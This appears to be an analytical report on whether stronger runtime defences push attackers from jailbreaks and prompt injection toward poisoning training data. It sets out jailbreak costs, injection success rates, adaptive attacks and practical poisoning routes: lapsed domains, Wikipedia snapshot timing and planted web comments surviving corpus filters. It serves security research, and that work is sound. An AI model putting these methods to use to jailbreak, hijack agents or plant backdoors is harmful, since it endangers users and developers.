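Online fraud would have grown even without the chip, because people began to do much more of their shopping online. American Banker, a trade newspaper, attributes the growth to e-commerce and data breaches, and notes that fraudsters were already stealing online before the chip arrived. Its article *Common knowledge was wrong* reports that merchants and card networks disagree about whether the chip moved fraud online. Both have an interest in the answer, since the networks promoted the chip and merchants had to buy the terminals.

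More shopping alone increases the amount of fraud but not the rate per dollar spent, so the rise in the American online rate counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Data breaches are harder to rule out because they supply more stolen card numbers, which could also raise the rate.

France and Australia give more support to the rival explanation. French banks had finished issuing chip cards before online shopping became common, yet online fraud still became the country's leading type of card fraud. In Australia, online fraud rose sharply in 2014, after the card networks introduced liability rules like the later American ones. But counterfeit fraud was rising too, because many cash machines still read the magnetic stripe. Since counterfeiting still worked, most of the growth in online fraud must have had another cause.

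Australia provided a second test in July 2019, when the payments industry introduced stricter identity checks for online purchases from Australian merchants but not from overseas ones. If fraudsters switched to overseas merchants, the fraud rate on overseas purchases should have risen as the domestic rate fell. The rates in the table, converted to cents per $100 spent, come from AusPayNet's *Australian Payment Fraud 2025* (2025).

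| Year | Australian merchants | Overseas merchants |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10.6 | 113.6 |
| 2020 | 12.6 | 101.9 |
| 2021 | 13.2 | 84.7 |
| 2022 | 11.1 | 89.0 |
| 2023 | 10.6 | 109.3 |
| 2024 | 9.7 | 120.8 |

From 2021 the domestic rate fell and the overseas rate rose, which fits displacement. But the reverse happened in the first two years, and in 2024 the overseas rate was only 6 per cent higher than in 2019. Overseas fraud nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024, from A$161 million to A$454 million, while spending with overseas merchants doubled. At the 2021 rate, the extra spending alone would have raised fraud to about A$320 million, which is slightly more than half of the increase. AusPayNet links the rest to weaker checks abroad and the growth of scam compounds in Southeast Asia. AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jul 24 – Jun 25* reports that domestic online fraud fell by a further 11 per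 cent in the year to June 2025, while overseas fraud hardly changed.

The chip probably did push some fraud online, most visibly in the United States, but people who cite the case often blame the chip for growth in online fraud that would have happened anyway. Displacement also did not permanently cancel the gains. Total fraud on British cards fell from 8.4 pence per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7 pence in 2025. In France, the online fraud rate fell from 36.4 cents per €100 in 2015 to 26.0 cents in 2017, as banks and merchants added stronger identity checks.

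### When police go after attackers

Law enforcement can also make attacks riskier or more difficult, by raising the risk of punishment or closing down suppliers. In *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement*, Png, Wang and Wang (2008) used an event study to compare the number of computer attacks around the time of enforcement actions with the number they would otherwise have expected. They found only limited evidence that enforcement deterred attacks within a country, but strong evidence that American enforcement increased attacks from other countries.

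The apparent origin of an attack can be misleading, because attackers often work through other people's computers. Some of these attackers may have moved their traffic abroad without moving themselves or changing their methods. Either way, the shift is spatial displacement, which takes much less effort than learning a new kind of attack.

International cooperation should make such moves harder. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (2017) covers denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or connection with traffic, in 106 countries from 2004 to 2008. Enforcing the international Convention on Cybercrime reduced these attacks by at least 11.8 per cent, but countries that opted out of full cooperation saw no similar effect. This study found some displacement too.

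Police have since concentrated on "booters", websites that carry out denial-of-service attacks for customers, often for a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied the largest operation against them. In December 2022 police seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. They also set up fake booters to attract customers and warn them that the attacks were illegal. A second wave of seizures followed in May 2023.

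Of the 48 booters, 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. The returning sites had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before, but the total number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 per cent and recovered within about six weeks. Some of the fall may have been the usual Christmas lull. All 11 booters seized in the second wave came back, and the effect on attacks was minimal. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found a similarly temporary fall after police seized 15 booter sites in 2018.

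Vu and colleagues think customers may have moved to new booters or other methods of attack, though their data cannot show which. New booters appeared after the first wave, and switching to one takes little more than finding its address. Moving to poisoning training data would take much more work, closer to building a booter than switching to one, and the attacker might wait a year to learn whether the poisoning worked.

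### How far the comparison goes

Card fraudsters could easily switch from making counterfeit cards to using stolen card details online, as other criminals already did, and they soon knew whether a payment had gone through. The two offences had similar demands and rewards, as Cornish and Clarke's theory requires, whereas prompt injection and data poisoning have much less in common.

Even a small difference in the skills two crimes require can stop criminals from switching between them. Smith and colleagues describe a Canadian study of the early 1990s, when counterfeit card fraud was rising. The researchers tested whether criminals who altered stolen cards had moved into counterfeiting as the equipment became available. They found that different groups were committing the two crimes, and that counterfeiters needed specialised skills and contacts. Poisoning could likewise become more common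 while prompt injection declined, without any attackers switching from one to the other.

British fraud figures offer one example that looks more like a move to poisoning. Banks now often send customers a one-time passcode to confirm a payment, and many criminals respond by tricking the customer into revealing it. Others persuade people to send the money themselves. Losses from these "authorised" payments rose by 19 per cent in 2025 to £576 million, while losses from all unauthorised fraud fell by 5 per cent. Among authorised payments, fraud that diverts money meant for someone genuine, which banks can often catch by checking the recipient's name, has declined since 2020. Investment and romance scams, in which the criminal is the person the victim means to pay, reached record levels in 2025.

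These scams can take months or years and require different skills from using a stolen card number, so criminals will evidently do slow, laborious work when it pays. In 2025 they stole about £2,300 in the average authorised fraud, compared with £132 in the average remote purchase on a stolen card. But UK Finance warns that many investment scams counted in 2025 began much earlier, so even this trend may not be a response to recent defences. Romance scammers can also tell from each reply whether a victim still believes the story, and drop those who don't, whereas someone poisoning training data has to do most of the work before getting any such feedback.

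## Measurements of how hard prompt attacks have become

Attacks on language models leave no record comparable to customers' reports of card fraud, so the best evidence of how hard the attacks are comes from people who attack models to test them, for a bounty or a salary. Their results help estimate two terms in the switching calculation, the cost of a runtime attack (c) and its chance of success (p).

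### How classifiers stop a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a dangerous request that it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks can still work, so several developers add classifiers, which are separate models that score text for signs of harm. An input classifier scores the user's prompt, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. A jailbreak has to get past both classifiers as well as the model's training. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but blocks more harmless questions.

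*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, but explaining how to purify restricted ones is not. A language model then wrote large numbers of prompts and answers of both kinds to train the classifiers on. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples without retraining the main model.

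Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that works on the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused harmless requests far more often than later versions did. Anthropic tested a more practical version only with automated attacks. That version refused over 95 per cent of them, while the model alone refused 14 per cent. It also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

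Further attacks exposed weaknesses in that design, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three replacements in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. All three score an answer together with its prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own. Two save money by sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the version designed for public use, a probe screens exchanges first and passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing, so it needs almost no extra computation.

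The table counts high-risk flaws, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. It shows running costs relative to the original design.

| Design | Attackers' queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
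| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the last design, for bounties of up to $35,000, and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk flaw, compared with about four expected from the same number of queries at the original design's rate. These numbers are small enough for luck to matter, and Anthropic replaced half the test questions during the testing. The fall in running cost is much clearer. If the original design still added about 24 per cent to the cost of running the model, the last design would add less than 1 per cent. It would also have refused only 0.05 per cent of real requests during a month's trial. Developers are more likely to keep a defence switched on for everyone when it is this cheap.

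An unclaimed bounty does not prove that a system is secure. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design that had no probe, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

A successful jailbreak may also be less useful to an attacker than it used to be. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two of the attacks that beat the original classifiers. The model normally got 74.2 per cent right, but only 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under the other. In the switching calculation, this lowers B, the value of a success, for an attacker who needs correct technical answers.

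### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. The experts took ten minutes to get answers to forbidden biological questions from the earlier system and more than seven hours from the later one, about forty times as long.

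Part of that rise came about because the ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, whereas the seven-hour attack was new. Once somebody publishes a new jailbreak, the next person may again need only minutes, until the developer fixes the weakness. The institute expects a novice starting from nothing to need far longer than seven hours.

Later figures do not show another rise on that scale. Xander Davies leads the team that carries out these attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given in December 2025, Davies said the attacks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Some developers' latest models took about five hours and others about 30 minutes, Davies said. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest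 chatbot. Six hours is much longer than ten minutes, so strong protection may have spread from biology to hacking, although the models and the requests were different.

These are hours of skilled human work, which automation could replace. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers. Human attackers had previously spent 3,700 hours on those classifiers with only one complete success. Automation makes expert hours a poorer measure of how hard an attack is, because a tool that took months to build may take little work to reuse.

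The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It also found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The time an attacker needs depends mainly on how much the developer has spent on safeguards, so there is no reason to expect jailbreaks to become harder everywhere as models improve.

### Choosing an easier model

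FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has compared developers by how much it costs to find jailbreaks for their models through random search. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into complete jailbreaks. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

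| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the experts' combinations worked on Grok 4.5. A newer model isn't always harder to break. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological questions on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four subjects.

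FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that the prices are the cost of searching with FAR.AI's own tools, not market prices. The $14,000 figure is also a minimum for this kind of search, and other kinds may be cheaper. Timm and colleagues left out the often more powerful attacks that adjust to the model's responses.

There are also reports of jailbreaks of the two strongest models outside this test. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks, and that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to hacking. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and the rest contained only public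 information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports that the company found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. The company accepts blocking some harmless requests in exchange for a wider safety margin.

Timm and colleagues point out that a terrorist who fails with one model can try another. An attacker who doesn't need a particular model therefore pays the lowest price among those capable enough for the job, which in July 2026 was closer to $58 than to $14,000. Open-weight models may be even cheaper.

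Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a legitimate need can apply for access to Mythos. As Fable becomes harder to jailbreak, attackers have more reason to seek access to Mythos instead, by lying on an application or stealing an approved user's account. Either would be displacement, but not towards poisoning training data.

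### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is harder to stop with classifiers like these, because the harm often depends on who gave the instruction. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever asked for it, but sending a file to an accountant is fine if the user asked for it and theft if the instruction came from a web page.

Developers usually report the attack success rate, which rises steeply with the number of tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of very strong attacks. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases with one try, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached up to 92 per cent.

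If every try had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 100 tries would have succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. The actual figure is much lower, probably because some cases resist almost any number of tries. Hijackers may get only one chance at each victim, but they can practise on their own copy of the agent first, so a one-try success rate can make an agent look safer than it is.

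Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

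Later models have done better on some tests. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding had a success rate of 0.41 per cent against that model, compared with 2.09 per cent against Opus 4.8. The test involved 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. It also reported that its smaller Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark.

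These results aren't all directly comparable. Opus 4.8 has a worse figure for coding than the older Opus 4.6, most likely because the tests were different. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is fairer and shows a fivefold improvement, though it covers only coding agents from one developer.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason to doubt low success rates. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The original tests had mostly used attacks that ignored the defence. This criticism applies strongly to FAR.AI's leaderboard, which excluded adaptive attacks, and less to the Fable 5 figure, which came from adaptive attacks. But a defence that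 adaptive attacks usually beat can still make attacks harder, because an attacker who needs expert skill and thousands of queries has to do more work than one who can paste in an old prompt.

Whether defenders can keep up depends partly on how much each side gains from extra computing power. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on attacks that have fooled it. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, attacks succeeded more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage. However, the largest models had only about 14 billion weights, and most of the tasks were simple classification, such as spotting spam, so the result may not apply to agents.

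### Changing the prompt

An attacker whose prompt stops working can write another, which is a much smaller change than learning to poison training data. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly jailbreaks change, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later.

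With false alarms held to 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks the detector missed from 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The detector labelled the new prompts itself, so retraining needed no further human work. But attackers can try to poison a system that learns from their prompts.

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about their detectors, so this does not show that attackers were responding to better detectors. Some people were probably looking for ways past the safety training that chatbots already had, and others may have just been sharing new ideas. The data does show that new prompts kept appearing, and that defenders who did not update their detectors fell behind within months.

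Anthropic's bounty programmes are better evidence of how attackers respond directly to a defence. Participants knew they were facing classifiers and developed new kinds of prompt to get past them. Changing the prompt could still work, even when each high-risk flaw took tens of hours to find. But participants had been instructed to attack through prompts, so we cannot infer what a criminal with a free choice of methods would have done.

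### What attackers now pay

The largest measured increase in jailbreaking time, from ten minutes to seven hours of expert work, is for getting help with biological weapons from a well-guarded model. If an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, the cost rises from about $17 to $700. The jailbreaker in the earlier example, who valued a jailbreak at $50 at most, would give up or use a weaker model. But even a $14,000 jailbreak would cost $14 per person if 1,000 people shared it before the developer fixed it.

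A more determined attacker might insist on breaking one particular model. In the earlier example, a poisoning operation cost $6,000 and had a 2 per cent chance of putting a working backdoor into the finished model, so an attacker who kept trying until one worked would spend $300,000 on average. Jailbreaking would be cheaper than that even if it cost 20 times FAR.AI's minimum for the strongest models, and it would be much quicker.

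The hijacker is closer to switching to poisoning. In the earlier example, one injection in 20 succeeded, about the same as the one-try rate for Opus 4.5. A fivefold improvement, like the one from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, would reduce that to one in 100. The hijacker would then earn $1,000 after costs from 10,000 injections, compared with $4,000 from poisoning. But this assumes that every available target improves as much as Anthropic's coding agents did. If the hijacker found 10,000 agents operating graphical interfaces, with the 17.8 per cent success rate of an unprotected Opus 4.6, injections would earn about $34,600. Safeguards would have to reduce that success rate to below 2.5 per cent before poisoning paid better.

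## Measurements of how much hostile text reaches a corpus

Stronger runtime defences can push an attacker towards poisoning only if text planted on the web has a fair chance of reaching a training set. In the earlier example, which used made-up numbers, the cost of prompt injection affected the hijacker's choice only when that chance was between 6 and 16 per cent. Researchers have now measured several of the steps between a web page and a finished corpus.

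### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most early work on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues investigated how an outsider could do this and found two methods that would have worked on datasets in everyday use.

The first method relies on expired domain names. Maintainers of large image datasets usually publish only a list of web addresses with captions, because storing and distributing the images would be too expensive or legally risky. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and a stranger can buy one and put a different image at the listed address.

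An attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images, or the larger COYO-700M by buying lapsed domains for $60 a year. Earlier experiments had poisoned image models by altering about that share of their training data. A budget of $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05 per cent of LAION-400M, 0.10 per cent of COYO-700M and 0.61 per cent of FaceScrub, a much smaller set from 2014. Older datasets were generally more vulnerable because more of their domains had lapsed. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

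Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains, served an error message instead of images, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images for each of ten target labels in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy mislabelled the chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases.

The second method depends on timing. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of every article instead of allowing crawlers on its live site. The snapshot software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider can predict, usually to within half an hour, when it will copy a given article. A malicious edit made just beforehand stays in the snapshot permanently, even if volunteers remove it from the live site within minutes, as they usually do with vandalism.

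Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of past edits that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect Wikipedia would block anyone who tried this on a large scale.

The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they had studied. Six datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a downloader reject any image that has changed. But hashes also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. This may be why three datasets released after the warning had no hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged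 the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had already used lapsed domains in this way and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Both methods give an outsider much less influence over a current language model. Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive that stores copies of web pages, so buying a domain later does not change the text already archived. Wikipedia supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but *SwaFlow* (2026) puts it at 0.04 per cent of the tokens in Dolma 3, a recent public corpus, compared with 76 per cent for Common Crawl. An attacker who wants to insert a large amount of text therefore has to get it onto ordinary web pages.

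### Comments as a way in

Many websites let strangers post comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a planted comment would get past the filters used to build Dolma 3.

They took 181,857 pages that Common Crawl had stored and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They replaced those comments with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran a program that extracts the plain text from a web page. The planted text survived extraction in 71.9 per cent of cases.

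Three filters came next. A set of rules dropped pages that were too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, or whose address was on a blocklist. A language filter kept only English pages. A quality classifier then scored the remaining pages and dropped those below a threshold.

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
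| Page passes the rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Together the three filters let through about 5.5 per cent of pages, so the inclusion probability is

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%

The filters assess whole pages, so a few dozen planted words seldom change whether a page passes. Pages with their original comments got through 7.2 per cent of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. They also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but the survival rate hardly improved.

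### What the 0.13 per cent means

Graf and colleagues point out that the figure for comments, 0.13 per cent, is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, 0.067 per cent, but the two percentages have different denominators. The first is a share of all the pages crawled, most of which the filters throw away, and the second is a share of the documents that remain.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model trained on Dolma 3, allows a fairer comparison. About 15 per cent of 252.6 billion web documents passed the rules and the English filter. At the same stage, pages with a planted comment amount to 0.28 per cent of the crawl, so they would make up nearly 2 per cent of the surviving documents (0.28 divided by 15), or about one in 50. That share, almost 30 times Wikipedia's, would stay the same if the quality classifier treated those pages like any others.

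But reaching 2 per cent would take a successful comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section. In a larger count of 372,883 such pages, only 84,429 accepted comments from people without an account. Commenting only on those pages would cut the share to about 0.4 per cent, before moderators or spam filters removed any comments.

The chance of success per comment posted is higher than 0.13 per cent, because attackers would target only pages with a comment section. Leaving out the 3.4 per cent factor gives 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4 per cent.

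Even this differs from i in the switching calculation, which was the chance that *enough* planted text gets into the corpus. If each comment got in or failed independently of the others, an attacker who posted 10,000 would get close to 400 into the corpus almost every time, more than the 250 documents that another team found sufficient for a backdoor. Graf and colleagues estimate that getting 250 in would take attempts on 100,000 to a million pages if the pages were chosen without regard to comments.

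In practice, the comments are likely to survive or be removed together. A developer who stripped out comment sections before filtering would remove all 400 at once. The attacker's i is therefore mostly the chance that no developer, website or crawler defeats the whole campaign, and nobody has measured that chance. If i is well above 16 per cent, the hijacker would choose poisoning regardless of what prompt injection cost.

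### Advertisements and rewriting

Attackers can pay ad networks to place text on other people's pages automatically, but that text usually doesn't reach Common Crawl. The page usually contains only an empty slot, which the visitor's browser fills after the page has loaded, and Common Crawl stores the page without running the code that fills it. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million slots on 330,567 stored pages.

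They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, as some other crawlers do. Most ad slots now filled, but 76 per cent held a separate embedded page whose contents never become part of the surrounding page's text. Another 5.6 per cent contained readable text, but it was all Google's own topic suggestions and stray code, with nothing written by an advertiser.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To find out what this does to poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in documents that had passed every filter, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them:

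- Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent of documents.
- Harmful answers survived in 70 per cent, but the trigger meant to call them up survived in only 6.7 per cent.
- Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2 per cent.
- Word-for-word repetitions, meant to teach a model to reveal its instructions, survived in 1.0 per cent.

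Rewriting would therefore be a much bigger obstacle to a hijacker who relies on an odd-looking trigger than to a persuader, whose message is ordinary prose. But the triggers remain if the developer also keeps the original pages in the corpus.

### What planted comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. The training text came from the web portion of Dolma 3, with added comparisons of Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, or Pfizer and Moderna that always favoured the same side. The researchers checked whether each model gave a higher probability to new sentences favouring that side than to the same sentences with the names swapped. A score of 50 per cent means no preference, and models trained without poison scored between 51 and 57.

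The table shows how many percentage points the poison added at two poison rates, each given as a share of tokens. Instruction tuning is the post-training step that trains a model on examples of good answers.

| Model size (weights) | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
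| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, even the lower poisoning rate clearly shifted the larger models. Its effect was almost four times as large at 1.3 billion parameters as at 65 million. The largest model trained on 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the same rate meant 20 times as many planted comparisons, perhaps 10,000 instead of 500. This fits the idea that the number of planted comparisons matters as well as the rate, although larger models may also learn more from each one.

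Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. At the higher rate, about 40 per cent of the shift remained after tuning in the smallest model, but less than 15 per cent in the two largest. At the lower rate, the remaining share fell from 60 per cent in the smallest model to about 20 per cent in the largest. The remaining shifts in the largest model averaged only two or three points over 60 test comparisons, so they could easily be due to chance.

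The planted text in these runs was laid out like a chat transcript, which a filter could easily spot. Text without question and answer labels, which looks more like a normal comment, shifted the untuned models about as much. After tuning, however, the largest model's preference was 0.3 points below that of a clean model.

The higher rate is also close to the most that comments could supply. If a page averages 1,000 tokens and a planted comment 50, comments on 2 per cent of pages make up 0.1 per cent of the text, so reaching that rate would take a comment on every page that allows them. The lower rate would take a comment on about one in a hundred of those pages, which is still a very large campaign.

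These results suggest that a persuader would struggle to shift a finished model's preferences through comments alone, if the trend continues in much larger models. They provide little evidence about the hijacker's chances, because none of the training runs included a backdoor.

### Real websites and other filters

To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues posted automated comments only on a private copy of WordPress, the software behind 85 per cent of the pages with comments. The copy was set to accept anonymous comments and had no moderator. They also began with pages that Common Crawl had already stored, whereas a real comment would have to stay up until the crawler's next visit, and the crawler may not return.

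*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked text that opponents of AI had put online to obstruct crawlers or spoil training data. One of the opponents' tools, Poison Fountain, gives crawlers plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Another, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated pages.

The researchers identified eight public websites that served such material and looked for it in Common Crawl. Common Crawl had stored none from five of them. One of these blocked AI crawlers, and another served pages that stayed blank until a browser ran their code. The other three, all run by the tools' own developers, had 564 distinct documents in the crawls from January to June 2026.

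Documents in Common Crawl may be filtered out before training, so Zhang and colleagues also searched FineWeb, a public training corpus built from it. The two 2025 crawls they searched contained 36 Nepenthes pages. In their simulation, FineWeb's filters let through 3 per cent of such pages, so about one of the 36 should have survived. They found exactly one among more than 443 million documents. A single page cannot confirm the rate, but this is a rare check of simulated filtering against a corpus that people can train on.

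The same text can fare very differently under other filters. The table gives the share of documents that survived those of three public corpora.

| Text | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages imitating web text | 3.6% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary pages from Common Crawl | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

DCLM's filters reject almost everything, so its low figure for Poison Fountain doesn't show that they recognise poison. Poison Fountain passed the other two sets of filters more often than ordinary pages did, mainly because all its text is in English, compared with 28 per cent of the crawl. When filters removed it, it was usually because it looked like technical documentation. None removed it for its errors, although people who checked a sample found errors in 70 per cent of the text documents.

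Poison Fountain's code did even better, passing the filters of StarCoder2, a public project for training models on code, 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 95.0 per cent for real code. But StarCoder2 collects code from public repositories, so someone would first have to upload Poison Fountain's code to one.

The filters were no better at recognising poison known to work. Zhang and colleagues compared examples from three published attacks with clean versions of the same documents, and the survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. Page layout mattered much more. Changing one formatting feature of some maze pages raised their survival rate under FineWeb's filters from 16 to 92 per cent.

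The amount of hostile text that reaches a corpus also depends on the program that extracts text from the pages. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compared three such programs on the same crawl, with the same filters applied afterwards. It found that 61 per cent of the pages that survived did so with only one of the three. A planted comment could therefore miss one developer's corpus and still reach another's, and the 0.13 per cent could easily be several times too high or too low for a commercial model. Leading laboratories may also crawl and filter the web quite differently from the makers of public corpora, and outsiders cannot check whether they do.

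Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *PermaFrost-Attack*, propose spreading small amounts of poison across many websites for future crawls to collect. But they tested the idea by fine-tuning existing models directly on prepared examples, which bypasses the crawler and the filters, so their results do not narrow the estimate of how much hostile text reaches a corpus.

### What the crawl already contains

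Few people seem to have used comment sections to plant instructions for models. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl for prompt injections. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Only 127 pages had one in a comment or other user post. If 3.4 per cent of the pages searched had comments, as in Graf and colleagues' sample, those 127 amount to about three per million pages with comments.

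These were runtime attacks, and 45 per cent of them were in the technical headers sent with a page, which are not part of its text. The search also relied on known phrases, so it would have missed poison written as ordinary prose. The low count shows that attackers rarely used comments for prompt injection, but it cannot rule out a quiet poisoning campaign.

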